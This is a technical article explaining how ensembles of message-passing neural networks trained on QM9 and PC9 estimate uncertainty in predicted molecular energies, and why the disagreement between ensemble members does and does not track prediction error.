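# Do Ensembles of Message-Passing Neural Networks Know When Their Quantum-Chemical Predictions Are Wrong?

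## What do these networks predict, and where do their errors come from?

Quantum-chemical property prediction means estimating a molecule's physical properties, above all its energy, from its structure. The established method is a quantum-mechanical calculation, which is reliable but slow. To save time, researchers run this calculation on roughly a hundred thousand molecules, train a neural network to reproduce the results, and then apply the network to molecules that nobody has calculated. Message-passing neural networks, which represent a molecule as a graph of atoms, are very accurate on average. They can still be badly wrong on individual molecules, and the predicted number alone doesn't show when this has happened. One common safeguard is to train several networks and treat disagreement among them as a warning. How reliable this warning is depends on where the errors come from.

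### The reference calculation

The slow calculation is usually density functional theory (DFT). A full quantum-mechanical description of ethanol would have to describe the joint behaviour of 26 electrons. DFT instead uses the electron density, a single function of position in space that in principle determines the energy exactly. But nobody knows the exact formula for one term of that energy, the exchange-correlation term, so every calculation uses an approximation to it, called a functional, such as the popular B3LYP. The chemist also picks a basis set, the set of simple functions that the program combines to build the electrons' orbitals. Chemists call the functional and basis set together a level of theory, and write it as, for example, B3LYP/6-31G(2df,p). The program starts from a guess at the density and repeats its calculation until the result changes by less than a set threshold.

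The networks usually predict the atomisation energy, which is a molecule's total energy minus the energies of its separate atoms. Ethanol's total energy is roughly −4,200 electronvolts (eV), but the free atoms account for nearly all of it, and the atomisation energy is only about −33 eV. One eV is the energy an electron gains in crossing a potential difference of one volt, and equals about 23 kcal/mol, the unit many chemists prefer. Predictions are customarily judged against "chemical accuracy", an error of 1 kcal/mol or 0.043 eV. Chemists care about errors this small because an error of that size in a reaction barrier changes the predicted rate at room temperature about fivefold.

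Two versions of the energy are in use: U₀, which includes the vibrational energy that a molecule keeps even at absolute zero, and E, which leaves it out.

### QM9 and PC9

The standard collection of such labels is QM9, which Ramakrishnan, Dral and colleagues computed at the B3LYP/6-31G(2df,p) level and described in *Quantum chemistry structures and properties of 134 kilo molecules* (2014). It holds 133,885 small organic molecules with up to nine "heavy" atoms (carbon, nitrogen, oxygen or fluorine) plus hydrogen, taken from a computer-generated list of 166 billion conceivable molecules. For each one, the team turned a text description into rough coordinates, relaxed these with a fast approximate method, and relaxed them again with B3LYP, so that every label belongs to a geometry at an energy minimum. Some molecules did not converge at first, and eleven still had not after five rounds of increasingly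 careful settings.

When Ramakrishnan and colleagues converted the final geometries back into text identifiers, 3,054 did not match the molecule they had started from. Some mismatches are artefacts of the conversion, but in others the atoms had rearranged during relaxation. Many groups drop all 3,054, as *Learning local equivariant representations for large-scale atomistic dynamics* does, which leaves 130,831. *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction* (Busk, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2021) uses the full set. Keeping the mismatched molecules should matter little for a network that takes the final coordinates as input, since each energy was still calculated for the geometry listed with it.

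Glavatskikh, Leguy and colleagues (2019), in *Dataset's chemical diversity limits the generalizability of machine learning predictions*, suspected that QM9 was not diverse enough to represent real chemistry. They searched a database of calculations on about three million publicly reported compounds for molecules within QM9's limits on size and elements, and named the resulting dataset PC9.

| | QM9 | PC9 |
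|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 133,885 | 99,234 |
| Origin | computer enumeration | publicly reported compounds |
| Level of theory | B3LYP/6-31G(2df,p) | B3LYP/6-31G(d) |
| Kinds of functional group | 71 | 97 |
| Functional groups per molecule | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Molecules without a ring | 10.5% | 40% |
| Radicals and triplets | none | 5,325 |

Radicals are molecules with one unpaired electron, and triplets have two. Functional groups are recurring arrangements of atoms, such as alcohols or amines, that govern how a molecule reacts. PC9 contains 717 hydroperoxides and 430 peroxides, while QM9 has neither. PC9 is more diverse in its functional groups and chains, but QM9 has about twice as many distinct ring frameworks (24,844 against 11,883). Roughly a fifth of PC9 also occurs in QM9, but the energies of these shared molecules differ because PC9 uses a smaller basis set. PC9 also lacks the vibrational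 calculations needed for U₀, so comparisons between the datasets have to use E.

### From atoms to an energy

Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that several existing networks for molecules were variants of one scheme, and gave it the name message passing. Each atom *v* carries a list of numbers, its features $h_v$. In one step, every atom collects a message from each of its neighbours *w*, adds the messages up, and updates its own features:

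$$m_v=\sum_{w\in N(v)} M(h_v,h_w,e_{vw}),\qquad h_v^{\text{new}}=U(h_v,m_v)$$

$N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of atom $v$, and $e_{vw}$ describes the connection between atoms $v$ and $w$. *M* and *U* are functions whose parameters are learned during training.

In ethanol, CH₃–CH₂–OH, we can treat bonded atoms as neighbours. An atom's initial features depend only on its element, so the two carbons start out identical, as do the six hydrogens. In the first step, the end carbon receives messages from three hydrogens and a carbon, while the middle carbon receives them from two hydrogens, a carbon and an oxygen, so their features now differ. The hydrogen bonded to the oxygen also now differs from the other five. In the second step, the end carbon receives a message from the middle carbon, whose features already reflect the oxygen. After the third step, the hydrogens on the end carbon also have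 some information about the oxygen in their features.

The next step is the readout. In networks built to predict energies, a small function typically converts each atom's final features into one number, and the prediction is the sum of these numbers. Ethanol has nine atoms, so its predicted energy is the sum of nine numbers.

A bond graph has no shape, however. Ethanol's OH group can rotate, and two stable arrangements with slightly different energies share exactly the same bonds. SchNet, the network that *SchNet* (2017) describes, deals with this by using the distances between atoms. *Quantum-chemical insights from interpretable atomistic neural networks* (2018) gives its update as

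$$x_i^{(t+1)}=x_i^{(t)}+\sum_{j\neq i} v^{(t)}\big(x_j^{(t)},r_{ij}\big)$$

where $x_i$ are the features of atom *i* and $r_{ij}$ is its distance from atom *j*. At the heart of the correction *v* is a product: the network multiplies the features of atom *j*, entry by entry, by a filter $W(r_{ij})$, a list of weights that a smaller network computes from the distance. The distance enters as a row of overlapping bell curves, $\exp[-\gamma(r_{ij}-\mu_k)^2]$ with centres $\mu_k$ at different lengths, so the filter changes smoothly as atoms move. Moving or rotating the whole molecule leaves every distance unchanged, and therefore the predicted energy too. Angles need no separate treatment, at least in simple cases: the two bond lengths and the carbon–oxygen distance in ethanol together fix the angle at the middle carbon.

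Busk and colleagues built their ensemble from a SchNet variant that also updates the features of the connections. It passes messages in three steps and connects all atoms within 5 Å of each other, bonded or not. All nine atoms in ethanol are that close together, so each atom receives eight messages per step.

### Four ways to be wrong

*Characterizing Uncertainty in Machine Learning for Chemistry* (Heid, McGill and colleagues, 2023) divides such a network's error relative to the DFT value into noise in the data, variance between training runs, and bias, which covers everything else wrong with the model. Bias therefore includes the effects of too little data as well as the limits of the architecture or the molecular representation. Distinguishing these causes is useful because they have different remedies.

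Heid and colleagues made an artificial dataset of 7.9 million molecules, then deliberately degraded it to study the sources of error one at a time. Before that, each molecule's "enthalpy" was an exact sum of fixed contributions from small groups of atoms. The data had no noise beyond rounding, and a message-passing network could learn it almost perfectly.

The first experiment tested the effect of label noise. With random errors of 1 kcal/mol added to the training labels, the network needed more data to reach the same accuracy but kept improving. When such errors were added to the test labels too, the same network's measured error levelled off at 1 kcal/mol. A noisy test set can thus make a model look less accurate than it is.

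The amount of training data affected how much of the error came from the randomness of training. Each training run starts from random parameters and ends in a slightly different place, so two networks with the same design and the same data give somewhat different predictions for the same molecule. This variance made up about 5–10% of the total error with small datasets and 60–80% with large ones. Both parts of the error shrank as data accumulated, but the bias shrank faster. The property was unusually easy to learn, and Heid and colleagues warn that for other problems the balance will shift at different dataset sizes.

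Architectural limits can cause large errors that are easy to overlook. A molecule's energy grows with its number of atoms, so a readout that averages the atomic contributions instead of summing them discards information the network needs. Heid and colleagues trained networks with both kinds of readout on QM9 molecules of seven to nine heavy atoms. Both looked acceptable on test molecules of the same size. On molecules of one to six heavy atoms, the averaging network's errors were up to four orders of magnitude larger than on the familiar sizes, and more training data did not help. The summing network also extrapolated imperfectly, but it improved with more data. Input features have a milder effect. Adding the sizes of the rings in each molecule to a bond-graph network's input cut its mean error on QM9 enthalpies from 0.30 to 0.19 eV.

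SchNet's errors on PC9 combine two of these sources. Glavatskikh and colleagues trained SchNet on QM9 and applied it to PC9, where its energies were off by more than 30 kcal/mol (1.3 eV) for all 883 triplets and about a third of the radicals. It always predicted that these molecules were more stable than they are. They attributed the errors to the input, which does not include the number of unpaired electrons. This must be at least part of the explanation for triplets, because a triplet and an ordinary molecule with the same atoms in the same places give the network identical input, so no amount of training can separate them. For radicals, the lack of examples in QM9 is probably just as important, since in a neutral molecule the list of atoms already determines whether the number of electrons is odd.

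### Why "aleatoric" is a misleading word here

Researchers usually divide these sources of error into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data and cannot be reduced by adding more data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's shortcomings and can be reduced with a better model or more data. In *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) give binding-affinity measurements as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, and the term makes good sense for laboratory data.

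QM9 has almost no noise of that sort because its energies were computed, not measured. Running the same DFT program twice on the same geometry with the same settings gives practically the same energy. The remaining scatter depends on the convergence thresholds, and *Lifelong Machine Learning Potentials* describes it as small for correctly converged calculations. Missing input can imitate noise, however. Heid and colleagues point out that QM9 energies depend on three-dimensional coordinates, so for a network given only the bond graph, the energy difference between ethanol's two arrangements acts like random noise. A SchNet-type network doesn't have this problem because it receives the same coordinates that were used in the DFT calculation.

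DFT itself has a sizable error. Ramakrishnan and colleagues recalculated 100 random QM9 molecules with more accurate methods and found that B3LYP was off by 4.5 to 5 kcal/mol on average, about 0.2 eV, and by as much as 16 kcal/mol in the worst case. SchNet reproduces the B3LYP values of U₀ to within about 0.3 kcal/mol on average, roughly a fifteenth of B3LYP's own average error. Dai, Adhikari and Wen (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning*, count the inexact functional as a source of aleatoric uncertainty. That is defensible if the goal is to predict nature, but it does not fit experiments that score a network against B3LYP, because the functional's error is in both the training and test labels and drops out of the comparison. Frömbgen, Surzhikova and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for In Silico Chemistry*, note that leaving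 out a source of uncertainty usually amounts to choosing a different benchmark. On QM9 the benchmark is B3LYP, so a low uncertainty there does not mean that a prediction will match laboratory measurements.

Papers in this field still use the word "aleatoric" mainly because many of the networks have a second output, a variance that the network learns to predict alongside each energy. Papers routinely call this variance aleatoric and the disagreement between networks epistemic. The second output can capture real noise when the size of that noise depends on the input. Heid and colleagues added noise of 20 kcal/mol to the labels of nitrogen-containing molecules and 2 kcal/mol to the rest, and the network predicted average uncertainties of 20.0 and 2.35 kcal/mol, respectively.

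But the same output also responds to other things. *Explainable uncertainty quantifications for deep learning-based molecular property prediction* reports an experiment that removed all nitrogen-containing molecules from the QM9 training data. The "aleatoric" estimate for nitrogen-containing test molecules went up, although their labels were as clean as before. The network's parameters for nitrogen had never been trained, so its second output was as unreliable for these molecules as its first. Heavy label noise can also inflate the "epistemic" part, because it can make training harder and make separately trained networks disagree more. The names *learned variance*, for the variance that the networks output, and *spread*, for the variance of their predicted values, avoid this problem because they do not presume a cause.

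### Error and uncertainty

Errors and uncertainties are both given in electronvolts, so they are easy to confuse. Frömbgen and colleagues define the error as the difference between a result and its reference value, and the uncertainty as the deviation to expect before anyone has compared the two. Suppose a network predicts −33.02 eV for ethanol with an uncertainty of 0.03 eV, and DFT then gives −33.01 eV. The size of the error is 0.01 eV. The uncertainty is three times as large, but that doesn't make it wrong, because it describes a range of possible errors and this one falls well within it. Judging whether the uncertainty is accurate requires comparing predictions with reference values for many molecules.

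Computing the error also requires the DFT result, and once that is available, the network's prediction is no longer needed. Busk and colleagues suggest keeping the network's prediction where the uncertainty is low and running DFT where it is high.

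## How do several networks give one prediction with an uncertainty?

Choosing which molecules to recalculate with DFT requires an uncertainty for every prediction. The standard way to get one from neural networks is the deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell published in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). Each network outputs a value and a variance, and its loss function penalises variances that don't match its errors. Several networks, five by default, start from different random parameters and learn the same task separately, and two short formulas combine their outputs. The original method also has an optional step, adversarial training, which adds copies of the training inputs that are slightly altered to raise the network's loss. Busk and colleagues applied the method to molecules without this step.

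### A network with two outputs

The SchNet variant that all members of their ensemble share comes from Jørgensen, Jacobsen and Schmidt (2018), in *Neural Message Passing with Edge Updates for Predicting Properties of Molecules*. Because SchNet's own filter depends only on distance, a carbon atom sends the same message to a hydrogen and to an oxygen that are equally far away. Jørgensen and colleagues gave each connection features of its own and recomputed them after every step from the two atoms that it joins:

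$$e_{vw}^{\text{new}}=E\big(h_v^{\text{new}},h_w^{\text{new}},e_{vw}\big)$$

$E$ is a small network. The filter now comes from $e_{vw}$ instead of the distance alone, so the message also depends on the receiving atom. In their tests, this change lowered the mean error for U₀ on QM9 from 0.0136 to 0.0105 eV.

Busk and colleagues lengthened each atom's list of features from 64 numbers to 256 and added the second output. A variance can't be negative, but the raw output of a network can, so they pass the second output through the softplus function, $\log(1+e^x)$, which is positive for every $x$. A small added constant, such as 10⁻⁶, keeps the result away from zero.

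The method doesn't depend on this particular network. In a follow-up on energies and forces, Busk, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Network Interatomic Potential Ensembles with Calibrated Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, used a different message-passing network called PaiNN. There, each atom contributes a share of the energy's variance, and the network adds up these shares just as it adds up the atoms' energies. (Strictly, variances add up like this only if the atoms' errors are independent.)

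### Learning a variance without labels for it

DFT supplies the right energy for each training molecule, but nothing supplies the right uncertainty. The network has to learn the variance from its own errors. To make this possible, the loss function treats each DFT energy as a random draw from a normal distribution, with the predicted value as its centre and the predicted variance as its width. A good distribution has a high density at the DFT energy. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that density, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, averaged over the $N$ training molecules:

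$$\text{NLL}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac12\left(\frac{\big(y_n-\mu(g_n)\big)^2}{\sigma^2(g_n)}+\log\sigma^2(g_n)+\log 2\pi\right)$$

Here $g_n$ is the graph of molecule $n$, $y_n$ is its DFT energy, and $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the network's two outputs. The first term is the squared error divided by the predicted variance, so a large error adds a lot to the loss when the variance is small. A network could bring this term close to zero by predicting a very large variance for every molecule, but the second term grows with the variance and prevents this. The third term is a constant and does not affect training.

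For a given error, the loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error. Suppose that a prediction is off by 0.02 eV:

| Predicted uncertainty σ (eV) | Squared error ÷ σ² | log σ² | Loss, without the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | −9.21 | −2.61 |
| 0.02 | 1 | −7.82 | −3.41 |
| 0.04 | 0.25 | −6.44 | −3.09 |

The loss is higher when the predicted uncertainty is half the right size than when it is twice the right size. The network can learn roughly the average squared error on molecules with similar features, but it can't determine its error on a single molecule in advance. Dai and colleagues show that if the variance were one fixed number for all molecules, minimising this loss would be the same as minimising the squared error, so ordinary training is a special case.

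The errors in the formula come from training molecules. A network can fit those molecules too closely and then predict variances that are too small for new ones, which is one reason Busk and colleagues recalibrate the uncertainties afterwards.

### Why training starts with the squared error

Training on the likelihood from the first step often goes wrong because molecules with large errors can have too little influence on the predicted value $\mu$. Each molecule's influence depends on the gradient with respect to $\mu$, which is $(\mu-y)/\sigma^2$ for the likelihood and proportional to $\mu-y$ for the squared error. Suppose two molecules have errors of 0.01 and 0.1 eV, and the predicted variances have already adapted to match the squared errors. The second molecule's gradient is then ten times the first's under the squared error, but only a tenth of it under the likelihood, where dividing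 by the variance gives gradients of 100 and 10 $\text{eV}^{-1}$.

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) call this a "rich get richer" effect in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*. Data points that the network already predicts well dominate training, while the growing variance predicted for the other points reduces their influence. They showed this on a sine wave with very little noise. A network trained on squared error reached the best possible fit within about 100,000 updates, but one trained on the likelihood still missed part of the wave after ten million.

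*Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2023) gives a second explanation. If a single predicted value has to serve two groups of data, one centred on 2 and the other on 5, and each group has its own variance, the loss has two separate minima. At each minimum, the prediction is near the centre of one group and the other group gets a large variance. Training that starts from a random value may end at the worse minimum.

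Nix and Weigend gave the remedy in 1994, when they introduced the two-output network. They advised training only the predicted value at first, with the variance held fixed. Sluijterman and colleagues note that deep ensembles and other popular methods skipped this warm-up. When they repeated the sine experiment with a warm-up, the network learned the curve.

Busk and colleagues use a gradual version, in which a weight $\lambda$ shifts the loss from the mean squared error (MSE) to the likelihood:

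$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\text{MSE}+(1-\lambda)\,\text{NLL}$$

For the first million training steps, $\lambda$ is 1, so the variance does not affect the loss. $\lambda$ then falls linearly to 0 over the next million steps. Training continues on the likelihood alone for up to another million steps, and a validation set of 10,000 molecules determines when to stop. Each step uses 100 molecules, so with 110,000 QM9 molecules to train on, the first million steps alone make about 900 passes through the data.

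The warm-up only postpones the division by the variance. With noisy data, the division is useful in the later stages of training because noisy labels should get less weight. But QM9 has almost no label noise, so a high variance mostly marks molecules that are hard to predict. The final stage of training gives these molecules the least weight, so one might expect lower accuracy.

The second output doesn't seem to reduce accuracy, at least on average. Busk and colleagues report a mean error of 0.0094 eV for U₀ on QM9, slightly below the 0.0105 eV of Jørgensen and colleagues' single network, and infer that the second output did not reduce accuracy. But they compared five large networks with one smaller one, so the result doesn't prove much. In the follow-up, Busk, Schmidt and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They trained ensembles of five networks on ANI-1x, which contains molecules in distorted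 shapes, and on Transition1x, which contains structures along reaction paths, using every combination of the two losses for energies and forces. In all four pairs of ensembles that differed only in the energy loss, the ensemble trained with the likelihood loss for energies had the lower energy error. On Transition1x, for example, when the forces were trained with the likelihood loss, using it for the energies too lowered the mean energy error from 0.0332 to 0.0303 eV.

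Seitzer and colleagues weaken the division throughout training. They multiply each data point's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treat this factor as a constant when computing gradients. Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary likelihood loss, while β = 1 gives the predicted value the same gradient as the squared error would. A β of 0.5 generally gave the best compromise in their experiments. Busk and colleagues found their own simpler schedule stable enough.

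### Combining the members

After training, each member $m$ gives a normal distribution for a molecule's energy, with mean $\mu_m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$. The ensemble's distribution is the equal-weight mixture of all $M$ of them. Drawing an energy from this mixture takes two steps: pick a member at random, then draw from that member's distribution. The mean of the mixture is the average of the members' predictions:

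$$\mu_*=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mu_m$$

To get the variance, we can use the rule that a variance equals the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. For one member the mean of the squares is $\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2$. Averaging this over the members and subtracting $\mu_*^2$ gives

$$\sigma_*^2=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2\big)-\mu_*^2=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{learned variance}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\mu_m-\mu_*\big)^2}_{\text{spread}}$$

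The second step applies the same rule to the members' predictions, so the total variance is the learned variance plus the spread.

Suppose that five members predict −10.02, −10.00, −9.99, −10.01 and −10.03 eV for a molecule, and each outputs a variance of 0.0001 eV². The mean prediction is −10.01 eV. The predictions differ from it by 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0 and 0.02 eV, and the average of the squared differences, 0.0002 eV², is the spread. Adding the learned variance of 0.0001 eV² gives a total variance of 0.0003 eV². The ensemble's uncertainty is the square root of this total, 0.017 eV. Two thirds of the variance comes from disagreement between the members. Standard deviations don't add up this way, so the two parts, 0.014 and 0.010 eV, give a total of only 0.017 eV.

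If the members disagree strongly, the mixture can have several peaks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace the mixture with a single normal distribution of the same mean and variance, which makes percentiles easy to compute. Busk and colleagues do the same.

The formula never gives a total variance smaller than the average learned variance, but the averaged prediction is usually more accurate than a single member's. So even if every member's variance matched its own errors perfectly, the total would tend to be too large for the ensemble's errors. Recalibration has to correct this as well.

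Some groups skip the second output, train on the squared error and use the spread alone. *Uncertainty estimation for molecular dynamics and sampling* (Imbalzano, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) does this for simulations of moving atoms, with a correction factor. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared the two approaches on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve and found that the spread of five squared-error networks was inferior to a learned variance. Busk, Schmidt and colleagues explain that such ensembles are weak because members trained on the same data often make the same prediction, and their agreement then hides any error due to noise or an inadequate model.

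### What makes the members differ

The spread can be informative only if training produces different networks. The networks in Busk and colleagues' ensemble have the same design, settings and training molecules, but they start from different parameters and are trained on the molecules in different orders. These differences can be enough, because a neural network's loss has many local minima and each run may settle in a different one.

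Bootstrapping is the classic alternative. Each member gets its own training set, made by drawing $N$ molecules at random from the original $N$ and putting each one back before the next draw. The chance that a given molecule appears at least once is $1-(1-1/N)^N$, or about 63% for large $N$. With 110,000 training molecules, each member would train on only about 69,500 different ones. Changing the data is a good way to create disagreement between models whose training always ends at the same solution. Neural networks already disagree because their training can end at different solutions, and they generally benefit from more data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their ensembles worse. Busk and colleagues tried it on molecules, saw no improvement in error or calibration, and left it out for simplicity. Imbalzano and colleagues still vary the data, but they give each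 member a smaller subset drawn without repeats.

Other groups vary the networks themselves. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) lists ensembles with mixed architectures and ensembles whose members receive different versions of the same graph. With mixed architectures, a flaw in one design can show up as disagreement with the others, but researchers have to develop and tune several designs. Busk and colleagues suggest randomised prior functions for future work, which add a fixed, untrained random network to each member. Such measures may matter more for molecules than for images, since Vieira and colleagues found that message-passing networks trained from different random starts end up surprisingly similar.

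### Five members or ten?

Busk and colleagues measured the error on QM9's validation molecules for ensembles of up to ten networks. Larger ensembles were more accurate, but the gains beyond five networks were small, so they used five throughout. They added the networks from best to worst, which makes the later ones look less useful than they would in a random order. Still, the follow-up also found only small gains beyond five on ANI-1x. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classification. Their error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was 22.2% with one network, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten.

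If the training runs are independent, averaging the predictions of $M$ ensemble members divides the variance caused by differences between runs by $M$. Averaging five members removes 80% of this variance, and averaging ten removes 90%. Averaging does not reduce errors that all members share.

Five networks are therefore enough for a good prediction, but they give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the members' predictions for a molecule follow a normal distribution with true variance $\sigma_{\text{true}}^2$, the variance $s^2$ that we calculate from $M$ of them obeys

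$$\frac{(M-1)\,s^2}{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}\sim\chi^2_{M-1}$$

where $\chi^2_{M-1}$ is the chi-square distribution with $M-1$ degrees of freedom. For five members, $s^2$ falls between 12% and 279% of the true variance in 95% of cases. The table gives the corresponding ranges for the standard deviation:

| Members | 95% range of the estimated standard deviation, relative to the true one | Average squared ratio of error to uncertainty |
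|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 to 1.67 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.55 to 1.45 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 0.74 to 1.26 | 1.1 |

The five predictions in the worked example are compatible with a true standard deviation from about 0.009 to 0.045 eV. Two molecules with the same true standard deviation can easily have spreads that differ severalfold, which limits how well the spread of five networks can rank molecules by uncertainty.

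The last column of the table shows a further effect. If uncertainties are the right size, the squared ratio of error to uncertainty should average 1. When the uncertainty is the standard deviation of a small ensemble, the expected average is higher, even if the errors follow the same normal distribution as the members' predictions. *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) gives it as $\nu/(\nu-2)$ with $\nu=M-1$, which is 2 for five members. The average is higher because all five predictions occasionally nearly coincide by chance, and dividing an ordinary error by their tiny spread gives a huge ratio. The expression has no finite value for three members, so Imbalzano and colleagues conclude that calibrating the spread takes at least four, and they recommend six or more where possible.

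These figures apply only to the spread. A learned variance adds to the total, so in the worked example the stated uncertainty couldn't fall below 0.01 eV even if all five predictions were identical.

The choice of divisor also has a small systematic effect. The formula for $s^2$ divides by $M-1$, as Imbalzano and colleagues do, but Busk and colleagues' mixture formula divides by $M$. With five members, dividing by $M$ underestimates the true variance by 20% on average. In the example, dividing by four instead of five would raise the stated uncertainty from 0.017 to 0.019 eV, which is small compared with the scatter that comes from having only five values.

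### What an ensemble costs

An ensemble of five takes five times as much computation to train as a single network of the same size, has five times as many parameters to store, and needs five evaluations per molecule. Training Busk and colleagues' QM9 ensemble takes up to 15 million steps in total. The members don't interact, so five processors can train or run them in about the time one network takes, and combining their outputs takes almost no computation. Busk, Schmidt and colleagues argue for these reasons that the overhead is small, which is true of the waiting time but not of the total computation.

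Five network evaluations still take far less computation than one DFT calculation, so running five networks instead of one matters little when screening a list of molecules. A simulation of moving atoms, however, may call the network millions of times in sequence, which makes a fivefold increase in computation harder to accept. Some groups therefore build ensembles whose members share most of their weights.

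## Why should disagreement between networks indicate error?

The spread is calculated from the members' predictions alone, without the DFT energy. If all five predictions in the earlier example had been 1 eV higher, the spread would still be 0.0002 eV². The spread can therefore indicate error only indirectly, through the way training makes the networks differ.

### What the spread leaves out

Suppose we could repeat a member's training endlessly, each time with new starting parameters and a new order of the training molecules, but with the same data and design. For any one molecule, the predictions would scatter around some average. Let $v^2$ be their variance, and let $b$ be the difference between their average and the molecule's noise-free DFT energy $y_0$. Every run makes the error $b$ on top of its own random deviation $d_m$, so $b$ is the shared error. The error of the ensemble mean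 is then

$$\mu_*-y_0=b+\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}d_m$$

To get the expected squared error, we square this and average over training runs. The cross term drops out because the deviations average zero. Since the runs are independent, the variance of the averaged deviation is $v^2/M$. If the label $y$ also contains random noise with variance $n^2$, this adds to the total:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu_*-y)^2\big]=b^2+\frac{v^2}{M}+n^2$$

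The spread estimates only $v^2$. For QM9 we can ignore the noise, so the spread goes wrong in two ways: it leaves out the shared error, and it doesn't allow for the benefit of averaging. Here are two cases with five members and a standard deviation between runs of 0.02 eV:

| | No shared error | Shared error of 0.1 eV |
|---|---|---|
| $b^2$ (eV²) | 0 | 0.01 |
| $v^2/5$ (eV²) | 0.00008 | 0.00008 |
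| Expected squared error (eV²) | 0.00008 | 0.01008 |
| Variance between runs, $v^2$ (eV²) | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Correct scaling factor | 0.2 | 25 |

Without shared error, the spread overstates the squared error fivefold. With a shared error of 0.1 eV, it understates it about 25-fold. (These figures assume the divisor $M-1$. With the divisor $M$, the spread averages 0.00032 eV², and the factors become 0.25 and 31.5.)

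In general, the correct factor is $b^2/v^2+1/M$. For five members, it equals 1 only if the shared error is about 0.9 times the standard deviation between runs. In practice, factors can be above or below 1. Busk and colleagues needed average factors from about 0.3 to 135, although theirs multiply the total variance.

The learned variance can capture some of the error that the spread misses. Each member learns it from its own squared errors, which include the shared error, so ideally it would equal $b^2+v^2$. The total variance would then be 0.0108 eV² in the second case, only 7% too large, but ten times too large in the first. However, each member learns from its errors on training molecules, which can be much smaller than its errors on other molecules.

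In *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026) trained ensembles of ten message-passing networks on 50,000 DFT energies, then fine-tuned them on 5,000 energies from a more accurate method. During fine-tuning, the learned variance for out-of-distribution structures fell to between a tenth and a hundredth of the squared error. They think the variance probably fell because it followed the shrinking errors on the training structures.

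### More disagreement can mean less error

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact relation between spread and error. We can split each member's error into the ensemble's error and the member's distance from the ensemble mean:

$$\mu_m-y=(\mu_*-y)+(\mu_m-\mu_*)$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members again removes the cross term, because the distances from the mean add up to zero. Rearranging gives

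$$\underbrace{(\mu_*-y)^2}_{\text{ensemble's squared error}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-y)^2}_{\text{members' average squared error}}-\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2}_{\text{spread}}$$

This holds for every molecule and any set of networks, independent or not. Suppose the DFT energy in the earlier example is −10.04 eV. The members' errors are then 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 eV, and their squares average 0.0011 eV². Subtracting the spread of 0.0002 eV² leaves 0.0009 eV², the square of the ensemble's 0.03 eV error.

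The minus sign means that, for a given average error of the members, more disagreement makes the ensemble error *smaller*, because the members' mistakes cancel better. Krogh and Vedelsby therefore wanted their networks to disagree, as long as this didn't make the individual networks worse.

*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) explains that this identity and the earlier formula are forms of the same decomposition. The formula averages over all possible training runs, while the identity averages over the networks at hand. Without label noise, the members' squared error averages $b^2+v^2$ and the spread averages $(1-1/M)\,v^2$, so the difference is $b^2+v^2/M$, as in the earlier formula.

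The ensemble mean's squared error can't be negative, so the spread can't exceed the members' average squared error. If the spread is large, that average must be large too, although the ensemble mean may still be exactly right. If the spread is small, the errors of the members and of their mean may be large or small.

### Why spread and error can still rise together

The minus sign matters when the members' average error is fixed, but this error varies greatly from molecule to molecule. Here are the expected values for three imaginary molecules and an ensemble of five, with the divisor $M$:

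| Molecule | $v$ (eV) | $b$ (eV) | Members' average squared error (eV²) | Spread (eV²) | Ensemble's squared error (eV²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.00008 | 0.00012 |
| Unusual | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Wrong in every run | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.2501 | 0.00008 | 0.25002 |

The identity holds in every row. Spread and error are both 25 times as large for the unusual molecule as for the familiar one, so the spread ranks these two correctly. The third molecule has the same spread as the familiar one but about 2,000 times its squared error.

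We can expect many molecules to behave like the first two because training forces all members close to the DFT energy at the training molecules, so both error and spread are small there. Further away, the training data constrain the networks less, and their predictions can drift from the right answer and from each other. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small networks on 200 random points of a square wave and found a strong though imperfect correlation between spread and error. Then, starting from one example, they repeatedly added to the training set whichever of 800 random inputs had the largest spread. The ensemble learned the wave with clearly fewer examples than when they added inputs at random.

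*Lifelong Machine Learning Potentials* likewise argues that, in chemistry, an ensemble underestimates the error where training data are missing, but its spread still grows there and can serve as a warning.

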